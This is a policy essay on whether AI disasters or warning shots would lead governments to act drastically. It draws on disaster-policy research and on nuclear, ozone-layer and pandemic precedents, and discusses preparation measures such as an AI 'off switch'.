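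The index also missed a major reform in Japan, which replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Officials scored their own work, as Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge, and no outside body checked the scores. If a country reformed soon after a disaster in 2008, the reform would have raised its score for 2007–2011, so the study would have counted the reform as part of the country's starting point. Most of the disasters also had far smaller political effects than Chernobyl or Sputnik. The study is good evidence that disasters do not reliably improve policy, but it does not rule out that a few exceptional ones do.

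### Why famous cases mislead

Earlier research suggested a stronger link between shocks and government action, partly because it consisted mostly of studies of one or a few disasters. People study events like Sputnik and the Exxon Valdez spill because of what governments did afterwards, and few people write books about alarming events that changed nothing.

To see how large this bias can be, suppose a researcher has records for 20 countries over 50 years each, or 1,000 country-years.

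| | Years | Years with a major reform | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shock | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Without a shock | 800 | 40 | 5% |

Here a shock doubles the chance of reform, but 90% of shocks lead to no reform, and two-thirds of reforms happen without a shock. A historian who studied only the 20 cases in which reform followed a shock would see reform after every shock. To learn how reliably shocks bring reform, a researcher has to start with a list of shocks and count those that brought none, as Birkland did when he included earthquakes that Congress ignored.

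### Repeated and extreme disasters

Several disasters may change policy even if one seldom does. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, argued that the accumulation of events matters more than the rarity of any one. Several floods in a row make it easier to agree on the problem and what to do about it. She tested this on American states' decisions to buy out owners of flood-prone land, using the floods in the ten years before each decision.

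Her results were less clear-cut than her argument. They supported the usual idea that a single event can trigger a change, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the total over the previous three years also mattered. For AI, this is a reason to take a series of similar incidents seriously without dismissing the effect of a single large one.

Experience of disasters can also narrow what governments prepare for. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) linked 673 disasters to 3,604 measures that cities reported taking against disasters and climate change. Nearly half the measures were aimed at the kind of disaster that had recently struck the region. Cities in regions with more disasters took fewer measures against other kinds. Deaths had little effect on what cities did. After economic damage, cities took more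 measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and officials appointed on merit.

This is discouraging for people who hope a small AI disaster would prepare the world for a larger one of a different kind. If cities are a guide, a government whose hospitals lost power because of an AI system would protect its hospitals, but would not necessarily look for ways to control a superintelligence.

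A very severe disaster may even delay prevention. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, model a government that faces two pressures after a climate disaster. Voters worry more about the next disaster and want the government to cut emissions. But the disaster also destroys wealth, and money spent on cutting emissions can't be spent on rebuilding. As the damage grows, the cost of rebuilding can outweigh the extra demand for prevention.

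Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with the storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Public concern about global warming rose most in the countries with the greatest damage relative to their economies, but the number of new climate laws rose least there. Luxembourg, which lost about 3% of its GDP, was the only country in the comparison that did not pass such laws more often afterwards. They do not present this as a definitive test, and a pattern among a few countries could easily have other causes.

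The model fits some AI policies better than others. After a costly disaster, a crash programme would compete with repairs for money. A ban on training more powerful models would cost the treasury little, although it would still need the attention of officials busy with the emergency.

### Is the policy drastic?

AI had Congress's attention in September 2026, but members agreed on little. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes them returning from recess to urgent warnings, without a consensus on whether to intervene. Drastic proposals followed quickly. On 23 September, Barrett (2026) reported on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, but the bill had not become law by early December.

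Drastic action is harder to achieve when it requires an agreement between countries, because no government can impose one on the rest. People who discuss AI warning shots often cite nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and pandemics.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty. Other governments asked for reports and some sent observers, but the accident had not harmed anyone abroad and American regulators could deal with its causes themselves. The American nuclear industry responded that December by founding an institute through which plant operators inspected one another's work, and operators around the world later copied it.

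Governments acted quickly after the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, which spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the material before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions, under which countries must report such accidents and can call on one another for help. They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and counted the Soviet Union among its members. But the conventions were modest. They closed no reactors, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary international action plan.

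Protecting the ozone layer comes closest to drastic restraint. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by about half. Later amendments turned this into a near-total ban.

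Governments were negotiating over CFCs before anyone reported the ozone hole, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits because it expected to sell substitutes. Those substitutes let consumers keep their refrigerators. Nobody has a comparable substitute for the most capable AI models, so a company or country that stopped developing them would have to give up their benefits.

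Epidemics have had weaker results. SARS led to stronger international reporting rules in 2005, while the 2014 Ebola epidemic mostly led to calls for better preparation. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led to a treaty, but countries took more than three years to negotiate it, the United States stayed out, and the World Health Organization cannot enforce it.

The strongest agreements came when an institution was ready to draft them, the harm crossed borders, and the main powers saw an advantage in cooperating. A clear cause also helped after Chernobyl, whereas governments still argue over where COVID-19 came from. But certainty is not essential, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. These lessons come from a few cases chosen because they are well known, so they have the same selection bias as the older disaster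 research.

### The dispute over COVID-19

Writers who think shocks would change little mainly cite COVID-19. In gain-of-function research, some virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The website If Anyone Builds It argues that even a remote chance that this work had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Few laboratories do them, and they have little benefit, according to the website. Yet as of August 2025 they were still largely unrestricted around the world, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them. If governments could not agree on this, the argument goes, they are unlikely to restrain AI, which has the backing of some of the world's richest companies.

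Critics reply that this is one example and that governments can be competent at one task and hopeless at another. Governments spent heavily to fix the Y2K computer bug before it could do much harm. The United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and it tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth. In all three cases governments acted on a danger before a disaster, but none required a powerful industry to give up its main product, so they are better evidence that governments will spend money on protection than that they will restrain AI companies.

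The pessimists are right that a shock doesn't reliably bring drastic action to prevent disasters, but the relief spending Congress approved in 2020 shows that governments can respond drastically to a disaster's effects.

A shock can lead to drastic action against something that did not cause it. The website *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but some American officials had wanted to overthrow its government for years. The website suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them were already prepared to do so.

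### Shocks that encourage more AI

In 2026, some researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence proposed a framework for judging possible warnings. Several of its conditions, such as suddenness, resemble Birkland's. Others concern the response to the event. It has to surprise people enough to change their minds, it has to turn them against further AI development, and officials need a suitable policy ready to adopt.

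Many alarming events would not turn people against AI. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, governments would want AI to design vaccines, and investigators might never prove that the attacker had used AI. A successful attack by armed robots would frighten people, but it would also persuade generals to buy robots to replace soldiers. A cyberattack on the water supply would bring demands for better AI to defend it. People who agree that an event was terrible can want opposite responses, as they do on gun laws after mass shootings.

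The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning that produces the response they want, partly because only severe restraint would meet their standard. Under the broader definition of mobilization, a huge programme of AI defence after a cyberattack would also count as drastic action.

### Why the next shock may be harder to handle

Mythos was in some ways an easy test. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that companies could use the model privately to find and fix their own software flaws, and that a few weeks' head start might have been enough. The paper discusses three problems for which improvising would work less well.

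A software company can send out a fix within days, but the vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment needed against biological weapons take far longer. If the government first learned of this danger when a developer asked to release a model, it might have to hold the model back for a long time while it built defences.

Once a company has published an open model, which anyone can download, the government cannot recall it as it recalled Fable 5, and users can remove its safeguards. Officials with no tests designed for such models might see a ban as their only option.

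The third is a shortage of computing power. If the military came to depend on AI while chips were scarce, the government might regret allowing exports months or years earlier. A new order could stop further sales but would not recover the chips already exported.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore expect a badly prepared government either to crack down too hard, because it has no milder measure available, or to find that it can do nothing useful. Civilian agencies without enough expertise could also leave the decisions to intelligence agencies, which favour secrecy and central control. Companies would notice if the government responded harshly to one that reported bad news, and an executive whose new model showed dangerous biological abilities might then hesitate to report them.

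Such forecasts are hard to check in advance. The cryptography talks suggest that companies were still willing to disclose dangers after the recall, but those talks did not involve the immediate loss of an important product, which would be a harder test of that willingness.

### Can anyone recognize the event in advance?

The three theories offer little help in answering this question. *Policy Punctuations*, a book chapter on the research, explains that the budget studies behind punctuated equilibrium count how many budget changes were of each size. These counts show how common large changes are, but not when the next one will come or whether it will be a cut or an increase.

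If each striking AI event independently had a 10% chance of leading to drastic action, the chance that at least one of ten events would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Drastic action would therefore probably come eventually, but someone who predicted it after any particular event would be wrong nine times out of ten.

A series of similar incidents may build alarm or come to seem ordinary, so real events are not independent. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, also notes that focusing events work differently across policy areas and over time. The rate at which oil spills led to drastic action would therefore be a poor guide to AI.

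Forecasters can do better by asking narrower questions, such as which proposals already have a draft text, which officials could act without a new law and when the next election is. They can also make conditional forecasts, for example that a blackout blamed on China would lead to tighter limits on chip exports. These forecasts are testable, which makes them more useful than a general prediction that a big enough shock will change everything.

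IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. Such a system could keep an incident like the Mexican hack from passing unnoticed, but it could not show whether Congress would respond.

### What preparation can do

Nobody can choose when a shock will come, so preparations have to be made in advance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch" for AI before there is any agreement to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but they argue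 that even people who doubt this should want the ability to stop.

The proposal accounts for the problem of delay. After a disaster, officials would have little time to find the largest collections of chips or work out how to verify that a rival had switched its own off. Barnett and Scher list how to design an emergency plan among their open questions, including how governments could learn the right lessons from an accident. However, a government could use much of the machinery for a halt to speed up AI development instead. A register of large data centres would help it enforce a halt, but a president could also use the register to choose which ones to take over for a crash programme.

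Preparation can give officials options that fall between a ban and doing nothing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, develop tests for open models on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. Requiring companies to keep records of what their AI agents do would help investigators establish the cause of an incident before rival explanations take hold.

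Advocates also risk their credibility if they present every odd laboratory result as a disaster, because officials may then ignore them when something serious happens. Some therefore advise deciding in advance what evidence would justify which response, so that people don't set the standard afterwards out of panic or self-interest.

Preparation can't guarantee that politicians will adopt the plan or use it as its designers intended. For example, Anthropic warned about Mythos, and the government later restricted the company's models. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that would be worthwhile even without an AI shock. Several of the biological defences that Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend would also help against a natural epidemic, including a system that detects new pathogens and a stockpile of protective equipment.
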